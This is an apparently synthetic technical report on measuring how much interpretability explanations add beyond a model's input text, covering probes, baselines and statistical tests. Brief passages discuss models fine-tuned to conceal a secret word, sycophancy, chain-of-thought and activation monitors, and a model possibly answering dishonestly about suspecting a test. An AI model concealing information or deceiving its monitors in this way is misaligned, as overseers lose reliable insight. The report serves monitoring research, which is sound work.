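# Measuring what an explanation of a language model adds beyond its input

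## What the input already determines, and what an explanation can still add

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In between, it computes layer after layer of long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Interpretability researchers try to turn those numbers into something usable, such as a score or a paragraph of English. Others rely instead on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In this report, "explanation" means any of these. People want explanations so they can audit models for safety, find bias, and predict what a model will do in untested cases. But an explanation can look informative while only repeating what anyone could have worked out from the model's input.

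The target model is the language model that someone wants to explain. An activation is the vector of numbers the target model computes at one layer for one token. A reader is a person, a classifier, or another language model that uses an explanation to predict something. Added information is how much a specified reader's prediction improves when that reader gets the explanation in addition to a baseline, which here is the input text.

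Suppose a user pastes a short biography into a chatbot and asks for career advice, and a tool attached to the chatbot displays "the model believes the user is a nurse". Tools built in very different ways could produce that line.

### Four kinds of explanation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They run many biographies with known occupations through the target model, save the activations, and fit the classifier to them. They then apply it to the new case to get a score for "nurse".

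A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent becomes active and give it a short label. In the example, a latent labeled "nursing and ward work" becomes active.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in prose. Activation oracles are verbalizers trained to answer a researcher's questions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle that is a fine-tuned copy of the target model and receives one activation vector per token at reserved places in its prompt. A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description.

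The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Here the line about the nurse comes from the model's own text, not from a tool that examines the model's internals.

Someone who has read the biography learns nothing about the user from the tool if the biography contains the sentence "I have been a staff nurse for nine years". If it only mentions night shifts, drug rounds and a ward, most people would still guess right. But the line can also be read as a claim about the model instead of the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user, and elicits them by having the model fill in a Wikipedia-style infobox with fields such as occupation. A reader of the biography can guess what the model would put there, but only by assuming that the model draws the same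 conclusions the reader does.

A real counterpart to this example comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot. The training data were synthetic conversations in which a language model played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The best probes reached accuracies of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that a declared set of simple inputs already allows. It revisits four influential probing claims, including the claim that language models represent user traits such as age and gender. When the floor comes from the wording of the input, some of the four claims hold up, while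 for others the text accounts for most of the result. The 0.98 accuracy on age is therefore hard to interpret until someone measures how well the wording of the conversations alone predicts age.

Later layers can make a property easier to extract, but they cannot contain anything about the user that the text lacks, as a short proof shows. Chen and colleagues found that probe accuracy generally rose with layer depth, and took this as a hint that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But easier extraction could explain that rise, so it doesn't show that the probes found information beyond the text.

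### Why an activation holds no more than the text

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about a value before learning it. For a property Y with possible values y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in bits. If the user could have any of eight occupations and all are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. Suppose every biography narrows the field to two equally likely jobs, say nurse and paramedic. Then 1 bit of uncertainty remains after reading, which is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), with X for the text. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

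I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

Let A be the activation, and let Y be a property of the outside world, such as the user's true occupation. With fixed weights (the numbers a model keeps from its training), the same text always produces the same activation, so A is a function of X. Then:

H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X), since A is already settled once X is;

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X, A) = I(Y; X), since setting X aside cannot reduce anyone's uncertainty.

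This is the data processing inequality. Processing data can lose information about something else, such as the user's job, but cannot create it. The inequality also applies to any description that a tool computes from the activation by a fixed rule. A probe's score or an SAE's list of latents therefore carries at most as much information about the user's job as the activation does, and the activation carries at most as much as the biography.

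In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the argument to BERT, an early language model, and got a stronger result. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one can in principle recover a sentence from its activations, so the inequality becomes an equality. The activations then contain exactly as much information about, for example, the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

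In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption that different prompts give different activations at the last token, for almost all settings of the weights in the standard kind of language model in use today. They also proved that ordinary training does not change this. When they compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, they found no two with the same activations. Their recovery algorithm, which uses the activations at every position of one layer, rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small with no wrong tokens.

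The activations contain all of the input text, but it can be hard to recover, particularly from a single vector. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct input text from activations. Fidelity was high when they supplied the activations of all tokens, but lower when they supplied only one. They ran this test because, if an activation contains the text in recoverable form, a verbalizer could answer a question by reconstructing the text and reading off the answer, a shortcut known as text inversion. For example, a verbalizer that prints "the user is a nurse" may have recovered only the words "staff nurse" from the input.

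Activations are not perfectly deterministic on real hardware, where the order of arithmetic operations can change the last digits. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how this variation affects the reliability of probes. But rounding noise is unrelated to a person's occupation, so it gives the activation no information about occupation beyond what the input already contains.

### The same information, more or less useful

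The inequality ignores the computation needed to extract information, which is why reading activations, or training language models at all, can still be useful. The standard example is encryption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, imagine messages intercepted from an opponent. Encrypted or not, the messages have the same mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. But an analyst with one afternoon could learn about the plans only from the unencrypted messages.

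*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose every possible sentence is assigned its own whole number. That number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, yet no one would choose to predict grammar from it. Mutual information ignores how much computation is needed to extract a property, so it cannot show how much of that computation a representation has already done. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed usable information (also called V-information), which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract from a source. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains that a language model's learned representation cannot have more Shannon information about a label than its input has, but it can have more usable information. Pimentel and colleagues had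 read the inequality as casting doubt on probing altogether, while Hewitt and colleagues read it as a reason to measure something else.

### What can still be added

The two-line argument holds when the reader has unlimited computing power and knows the target model's weights, and the process is deterministic. Real readers and chatbots don't meet these conditions, and each unmet condition leaves room for an explanation to add something.

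An explanation can add the results of computation that the target model has already done on its input. For example, a biography might never name a job but mention a pay band, a union and a shift pattern. The target model may have combined these clues by its middle layers, so that a linear classifier can pick out "nurse" from the activation but not from a count of the words. How much this helps depends on the reader. A strong language model that reads the same biography can combine the clues itself, so it gains nothing. An explanation that beats a word-count classifier but not a strong reader has not revealed anything hidden, though it has saved somebody work, which may well be worthwhile because probes take little compute to run.

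Facts stored in the weights are different, because a reader can't work them out from the text alone. Suppose the biography contains the line "I have been with Marlowe House since 2019", and the target model learned in training that Marlowe House is a nursing agency. A reader who has never heard of Marlowe House can't infer this from the line. In the notation above, the activation depends on both the text and the weights W, so A = f(X, W). The argument that A was redundant assumed that W was known. For a reader who does not know W, I(Y; A | X) can be above zero whenever Y depends on W.

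An explanation can also reveal the model's own tendencies. If the biography describes a woman named Maria who works in an operating theater, a careful reader would be unsure whether she is a surgeon or a nurse, but the target model might predict nurse every time. That tendency is a fact about the model's weights, and it is the one that matters to someone worried about bias.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a clear example of this, using models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Three versions of one base model received identical text, and the same verbalizer gave a different answer about each. The paper notes that text inversion cannot explain the difference, because there was only one text to invert.

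Li and colleagues call information privileged only if someone can get it from a model's internals but not from black-box access such as prompting. This category is narrower than information absent from the text. If prompting the chatbot reveals what Marlowe House is, that fact was in the weights but is not privileged.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the particular activation matters when weights and text are held nearly constant. They gave four target models moral questions with a hint attached and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. The monitors are small add-ons to the target model that use its stored internal state. Some were trained on the state from the original run, others on the state after a rerun with paraphrased text, different formatting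 or an extra system prompt. The score was AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Monitors on the original state scored 0.96 to 0.98, and across the experiments they consistently beat the best of the altered versions, but by at most 0.014. The altered runs still used the target model's weights, so the result does not mean that an outsider with only the text would do nearly as well.

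The remaining source is chance. Chatbots usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the input does not determine which token is picked. Suppose the biography is ambiguous, and the model's reasoning leads to "nurse" in seven runs out of ten and "doctor" in the other three. Someone predicting from the prompt alone whether the final advice will be for a nurse can be right at most 70% of the time, while someone who also reads the chain of thought may be right nearly always. The prompt leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which occupation the model will settle on, and the chain of thought can resolve it.

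Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this precise. Let Z be the chain of thought and δ the gain in accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads Z and the prompt over an ideal one that reads only the prompt. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with information in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them). In the example the right-hand side comes to about 1.1, which rules out nothing, as no accuracy gain can exceed 1. The bound bites when the information is small: at 0.01 units the gain is at most 0.14, and at zero there is none. Nor does it promise anything about actual monitors, which may fail to extract what the chain of thought contains.

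Once the model has begun to write, its activations also depend on which words were randomly sampled. Those words are in the transcript, so if the baseline includes the full transcript, the activations are again a function of the text and the model's weights.

| Kind of explanation | Computation already done | Facts in the target's weights | Outcome of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, for the one property in its training labels | Yes, if the activation carries the fact | Only what the transcript already shows |
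| SAE | Yes, as far as the labels capture it | Yes, if some latent corresponds to the fact | Only what the transcript already shows |
| Activation verbalizer | Yes, in prose | Yes, but its own knowledge can get mixed in | Only what the transcript already shows |
| Chain of thought | Yes, as written steps | Yes, if the model writes the fact down | Yes |

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, concludes from the same considerations that a monitor that sees the transcript plus something else can outperform one with the transcript alone only on claims that the transcript does not settle. A test made up entirely of claims about what the user wrote therefore cannot show an advantage from reading activations, even if one exists.

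### Added information, faithfulness and causal use

Added information concerns a reader's predictions. It is often confused with faithfulness, which is whether the explanation describes the computation the model actually performed, and with causal use, which is whether the model uses the information a researcher has decoded from it.

An explanation can be completely faithful to the model and still add nothing to the input. If the biography opens with "I am a nurse", and the model represents that and relies on it, the tool's line is entirely true but redundant for anyone who has read the first sentence.

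Conversely, an explanation can be wrong about the mechanism and still add information. Suppose a verbalizer produces "the model infers nursing from the mention of night shifts", when the model actually inferred it from the user's first name. A reader who was unsure what the model had concluded can now predict its advice better, but will be misled about what happens if the name changes. Chains of thought carry this risk in particular. Anwar and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can be informative about a model's output even when it is a rationalization after the fact or simply contains pieces of the output.

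Showing that a model uses the information in an activation takes a separate experiment, because the information can be present without being used. Chen and colleagues pushed the chatbot's activations along directions taken from their probes, for instance toward "low socioeconomic status", and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers to 30 questions per attribute shifted to match. The shift was recognizable in 93% to 100% of cases with the probes they had trained for steering, but only 80% to 93% with the probes that were best at reading the attributes. In one case, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before the push toward low status, and afterward said that no direct flights existed.

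The directions behind the probes can change what the chatbot tells a user even when the probe readings add little about who the user is. Someone who has the conversation may already be able to guess the user's age or education from the wording. But intervening on these directions doesn't show how the chatbot treats users when nobody intervenes, since the intervention may be larger than any change that occurs in an ordinary conversation.

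## Choosing the baseline and reading the difference

To measure added information, a researcher runs the same reader twice, once with the input text alone and once with the text plus the explanation, and subtracts the first score from the second. The result depends on what the reader has to predict, how well it reads, and whether anything besides the explanation changed between runs. The same procedure works for probes, SAEs, verbalizers and chains of thought.

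### Stating the claim and naming the reader

People may use the tool's line "the model believes the user is a nurse" in different ways. One person may treat it as a claim about the input and check it against the user's real job. Another may use it to learn what the target model knows, for example whether it knows that Marlowe House is a nursing agency, and check it against the model's answers when asked. A third may use it to predict behavior and check it against the advice the model then gives. These claims need different answer keys, and an explanation can do well on one while adding nothing on another, so the researcher should write down the claim before picking a baseline.

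The result holds only for the reader tested, so the next step is to name that reader and state how much of the text it sees, how many labeled examples it trained on, and whether it may query the target model.

Papers often report the gap between the score of a probe, which uses the model's activations, and the score of a text classifier. This gap is a useful first check, but it doesn't show what the probe would add to the text, because two classifiers with equal scores may get different cases right. Measuring what the probe adds requires comparing a classifier that receives both the text features and the probe's output with one that receives only the text features.

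### A ladder of baselines

The baselines below run roughly from weak to strong.

| Baseline | What a gain over it supports |
|---|---|
| Majority class (always give the commonest answer) | There is some signal about the property |
| Word identity (the word itself, or its vector before any processing) | The property is more than a fixed feature of single words |
| Bag of words (counts of words or short character sequences) | Vocabulary alone does not account for the score |
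| Untrained copy of the target model (same design, random weights) | Training made the property easier to extract |
| Independent text encoder (another model that turns text into vectors) | The target's activations offer something that general-purpose processing of the text does not |
| Target model reading the text | The explanation offers something the model does not give when prompted |
| Stronger model reading the text | A very capable reader could not work it out from the text |
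| Text plus the target model's output | The visible transcript does not already show it |

For a claim about the input, the right baseline is the best reader that could do the same job without the explanation. For a claim about the target model's knowledge, the baseline is a reader without access to the target's weights. If the claim is that this knowledge is privileged, prompting the target model itself is a second necessary baseline. For a claim about the model's future behavior, the baseline reader should see everything visible so far, including the model's output.

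The choice of baseline can change a result a great deal. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe that told ten emotions apart with 63.6% accuracy. That is 53.6 points above chance, which is 10%, but 9 points above a classifier that used only weighted word counts (TF-IDF), which reached 54.6%. A probe on the word vectors that enter the network reached 54.5%.

Trying several simple baselines is better than relying on one, because nobody knows in advance which shortcut a dataset contains. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, word pairs, short character sequences and the number of characters in the prompt, then used the character sequences as its text-only baseline because they performed best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise reports how far each probe outperforms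 the strongest of its baselines, some of which use simple facts such as a question's length and whether it mentions a year.

But even the best word-count baseline misses meaning that a reader would get from the text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) beat word counts by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on one model and 0.03 to 0.08 on another. The larger gap shows only that the probes capture something word counts miss, though the paper takes it as a sign of information beyond the text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes scored 0.97 on sentiment and word counts scored 0.83, a gap the paper attributes to phrases like "not bad", which any fluent reader understands.

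The last baseline in the table matters most for written explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a target model would answer a slightly changed question. The predictors received the original question and the target's answer to it whether or not they also received the explanation, so the explanation's measured benefit did not include revealing that answer.

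### Matching the two sides

The baseline needs the same context as the explanation method. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) tested whether an activation oracle could say why a model was about to go back over its reasoning. A language model that saw only the few tokens whose activations went to the oracle got 0 of 181 cases right. When it also saw the user's prompt, it got 51 right. The oracle beat both baselines, but its lead over the first is badly inflated because that baseline lacked the prompt.

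A comparison can also be unfair to the oracle if it receives too few activations. On a similar task, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. It matched a reader of the full text at about 20 activations. They recommend varying the number of activations before comparing an oracle with a text baseline.

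Hiding text from the text reader causes a less obvious mismatch. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a test cuts off the start of a chain of thought, a probe on the later activations can beat the text reader by text inversion, which means recovering the missing words from the activations.

The probe and the baseline also need the same labeled examples and the same training procedure. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count baseline for toxic text scored 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A researcher who trained the probe on 5,000 examples and the baseline on 500 would credit the activations with a gain that came from the extra labels.

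The effect can be much larger when one side has no task-specific training. Ivanova and colleagues tested predictions of whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Probes scored above 0.90 AUROC on a kind of problem they had not been trained on, while GPT-5.2, given the chain of thought, did worse than chance. Much of this gap probably came from training on examples of the task, because a trained word-count classifier also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin without using activations. GPT-5.2 also answered yes far too often, in some versions for every case, when only half the cases were positive.

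The fair baseline for a verbalizer is a model trained the same way, but on the text instead of the activations. Li and colleagues built one by fine-tuning a model on the verbalizer's question-and-answer data.

The baseline also has to get the same number of attempts as the method it is compared with. Taking the best probe score from 30 layers gives the probe 30 chances to score well by luck, unless the researcher chose the layer on separate data. *Represented but misread* (2026) avoids this in its comparisons across models by fixing the layer at two thirds of the network's depth, and it runs the text baselines on the same data splits as the probes. Patchscopes, one of the verbalization methods Li and colleagues tested, produces an answer for each layer of the verbalizer, and the usual scoring counts it as right if any of those answers is right, while the text reader gets only one attempt.

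Finally, the scoring rule can favor one side's way of answering. Li and colleagues followed earlier work in looking for the right answer within the first 20 tokens, which they note penalizes an ordinary chatbot because it may still be on its opening sentence by then. Scoring yes-or-no questions by accuracy can cause a similar problem. One oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested said "No" so often that its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Its AUROC on the same task was 0.83, which shows that it ranked the cases well but its threshold for answering "Yes" was too high.

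### When the baseline is too strong

A weak baseline makes an explanation look better than it is, but a strong one can leave no room for improvement. If a reader gets 198 of 200 questions right from the text, even the best possible explanation can add only two correct answers, and we can learn almost nothing from a difference of zero. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all their tests of whether explanations recover known facts, and they use those tests to compare natural language autoencoders with each other. Ivanova and colleagues report in *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* that current models have saturated the existing benchmarks for monitoring chains of thought, so they built tasks on which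 GPT-5.2 does poorly.

Mayne and colleagues allow for limited room by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 75% to 80% gives a normalized gain of 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, or a fifth of the possible improvement. Normalized gain becomes unstable when the baseline is close to perfect. A perfect score may also be impossible, because a target model that samples its answers will not always give the same one. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting the most likely answer of the target model Qwen3-32B would give a normalized gain of only 0.78.

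The baseline can also change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave consistently with the rules it states. The model's behavior became more predictable in general, and a reader's score without the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. That left less for the rules to add, even if they were no worse than before, so it is important to report both scores along with the difference.

A difference of zero can hide a real effect even when the baseline leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. Across all questions, the target's own activations had little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe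 that detected whether the other model knew the answer would usually be right about the target too.

They then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on mathematics. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could have exploited the fact that one model was always wrong when the other was right.

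Asking the target model a follow-up question is a more debatable baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model, while answering, suspected that it was being tested. If asked afterwards, the model could go back over the whole transcript and combine clues that it had not combined at the time, so a correct answer would not show that the suspicion was there earlier. It might also answer dishonestly. The follow-up question is too strong a baseline for a claim about what the model suspected while answering, but it is the right one for a claim that the information is privileged.

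### Controls for a positive difference

A positive difference may be unrelated to this input or this model. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) gives the rule that each control should isolate one rival explanation.

One control gives the reader an explanation from a different input, with the usual style and typical content but no connection to the question. If it helps as much as the real explanation, the reader was benefiting from the format or from general hints about likely answers. The swap should be between similar items. The Pythia study, which moved activations from one model into another, used a strict version of this control, swapping only between prompts of equal length. It excluded prompts without a partner because they would have kept their own activations.

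To test whether the gain depends on the target model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Most of the benefit was available from any capable model that tried to justify the answer, and only about four percentage points depended on which model wrote the explanation.

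Researchers can score a verbalizer's description of one model against another model's answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this for a set of fine-tuned models, each with its own target word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different target word, so a correct "book" is weak evidence. False hits were rare for most other words. In the secret-word test from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the verbalizer named another model's word at no more than 2.8% of positions.

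An empty explanation of the same length, such as a neutral paragraph, shows whether a longer prompt alone changes the reader's answers. The equivalent for a verbalizer is to run it with no activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tried this with questions about topics that Chinese models censor, and the answers were at least as good as those with activations because the oracle had already learned the censored facts.

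None of these controls detects an explanation that only reveals the model's answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) recommend a leakage baseline, an "explanation" that only names the class the model predicted. When they hid the class names from the reader, this baseline beat every real explanation method.

### Testing the difference on paired answers

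Suppose a reader answers 200 questions, getting 150 right from the text alone and 160 right with the explanation. The gain of ten comes from 18 answers that went from wrong to right and 8 that went from right to wrong. Of the other 174 questions, the reader got 142 right both times and 32 wrong both times.

McNemar's test uses only the 26 answers that changed. The 174 others add equally to both scores, so they can't show which condition is better. If the explanation made no difference on average, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The question is then how often 26 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8:

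p = 2 × [C(26,18) + C(26,19) + … + C(26,26)] / 2²⁶ = 2 × 2,533,987 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.08.

Here C(26,k) is the number of ways to pick k of the 26 answers, and the factor of 2 counts the equally uneven splits in the other direction. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in thirteen, so the ten extra answers are suggestive but not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The exact calculation is worth using. A common approximation compares (18 − 8)² / 26 = 3.85 with the chi-squared distribution and gives a p-value just under 0.05. A test that ignores the pairing, treating 75% and 80% as scores from two separate groups of questions, gives about 0.23.

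The same rise of ten can be much stronger or weaker evidence depending on the gains and losses behind it. The p-value is about 0.002 with ten gains and no losses, but about 0.28 with 40 gains and 30 losses. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two totals.

The test assumes that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions came from 20 biographies, one bad explanation could flip ten answers at once, and p would be too small. Researchers who run several comparisons also need a stricter threshold. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 would drop to about 0.008. If the reader samples its answers, some will change between runs even when it gets no explanation. Researchers can count these changes by running the reader a second time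 on the text alone.

The paired test also works for the controls. If an explanation from another input gets 157 right, the relevant comparison is 160 against 157 on the same questions.

| Difference | What it can mean | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The explanation repeats what the reader got from the text | Try a weaker reader, which may still gain |
| Zero | The reader had almost no room to improve | Use harder questions, or ones on which the target model makes unusual errors |
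| Zero | The reader ignores the explanation | Supply a plainly false explanation and see whether any answers change |
| Zero | Gains and losses cancel out, or the baseline succeeds by proxy | Count the changed answers; score the cases where target and baseline model disagree |
| Positive | The explanation adds information about this input and this model | The gain is larger than with shuffled, foreign and empty explanations |
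| Positive | Any sensible explanation would have helped | A foreign explanation does as well |
| Positive | The text-only side had less context, fewer labels or a worse answer format | Match them and run the comparison again |
| Positive | The explanation gives away the answer | Compare it with a leakage baseline |
| Negative | The explanation is false, or true but misleading | Read the explanations behind the lost answers |
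| Negative | The extra text distracts the reader | An empty explanation of the same length also lowers the score |
| Any | Chance | Run the exact paired test, then add questions |

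## Checking that the probe itself is not doing the work

A probe learns from labeled examples of the property it is supposed to find, so it needs its own check. Researchers fit the probe to most of the labeled activations and score it on the rest. A high score could mean that the target model computed the property, or that the probe learned which words go with which labels and used the activations only to identify each word.

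Researchers first debated this for part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can learn to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) built a lookup table that takes this shortcut by giving every word its most common tag. The table got 89.9% of the words right in a standard collection of newspaper text.

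### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the probe a task it can solve only by memorizing. They worked with ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Take each distinct word in the collection and draw a tag for it at random, with common tags drawn more often. "Walk" might get "adverb".
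2. Relabel all the text, so that every "walk" is an adverb whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations with the new labels, and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract: selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to recognize each word and recall its tag. This also works on held-out sentences, because most of their words appear in the training sentences.

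| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points better on the real tags and 21.6 points better on the nonsense ones, so this lead on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 points.

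Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies on word identity in the first layer, where it is easier to read because that layer is closer to the words. This is plausible, but the control shows only that the probe could have memorized, not that it did so on the real tags.

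### What selectivity leaves out

A control task measures how well a probe can memorize labels from a given set of activations, not how much the input reveals about the property. Suppose every nurse's biography contains the word "nurse". A probe for occupation needs only one simple rule, while a probe for random labels would have to memorize a long list, so selectivity would be high. Yet searching the text for "nurse" would work just as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may well be true here, but the input text also encodes it.

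The part-of-speech figures show how much this matters. Against the 89.9% that a lookup table reaches, the linear probe's lead is about 7 points, not 26. (The comparison is rough, since the two studies prepared the text slightly differently.)

The subtraction can also produce misleading values. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity while two language models were training. For two grammatical properties, a word's depth in the sentence's structure and the distance between linked words, selectivity was negative throughout because word identity was easier to read out than the true values. For tasks about short word sequences, no sequence appeared in both the training and the test data, so the control probe could not use memorized sequences and did worse than always guessing the average. This made selectivity higher than the real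 score. Readers need both scores to spot either problem.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which gets the tags by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, the method would rank last in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The representation helps with the control task because it carries word identity. The ELMo results are consistent with this, since the same linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right from the first layer but only 65.2% from the second.

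### Probing an untrained network

Another control keeps the real labels but trains the probe on an untrained target model. Zhang and Bowman trained recurrent networks on language modeling, translation and two other tasks, and left one network with random weights. They trained the same kind of probe, with 1,000 hidden units, on each network's activations, using all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labeled sentences.

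| Labeled sentences used | Lookup table (%) | Untrained network, first layer (%) | Language model, best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the labels, the probe on the untrained network scored only 3.2 points below the probe on a language model trained on 63 million sentences. An untrained network still mixes neighboring words into each activation, so a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. With 1% of the labels, the probe on the untrained network has too few examples to do this and scores below the lookup table, while the probe on the trained model loses only about two points.

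Zhang and Bowman tested this account by training classifiers to name a neighboring word from a single activation. The classifiers did better with activations from the untrained network than with those from any trained one. Training had made neighboring words harder to recover and grammar easier to learn from a few examples.

Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls by putting an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Those scores alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech, but selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for ELMo. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that random labels and random representations are equivalent controls when researchers measure results as information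 instead of accuracy.

An untrained network still receives the text, so even when the trained model outperforms it, a good reader might find the property from the text alone.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

The size of the probe and the number of labels affect both controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that takes both into account. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the right tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message also needs bits to convey the probe.

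The variational code pays for it directly, by counting the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, and she uses the probe to send the next batch more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with the amount of data roughly doubling each time. The total is

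L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next batch of tags | their activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first batch and pᵢ is the probe after round i. If the probe learns the pattern from a few examples, the later batches are cheap. If it has to memorize each word, they stay expensive.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
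|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
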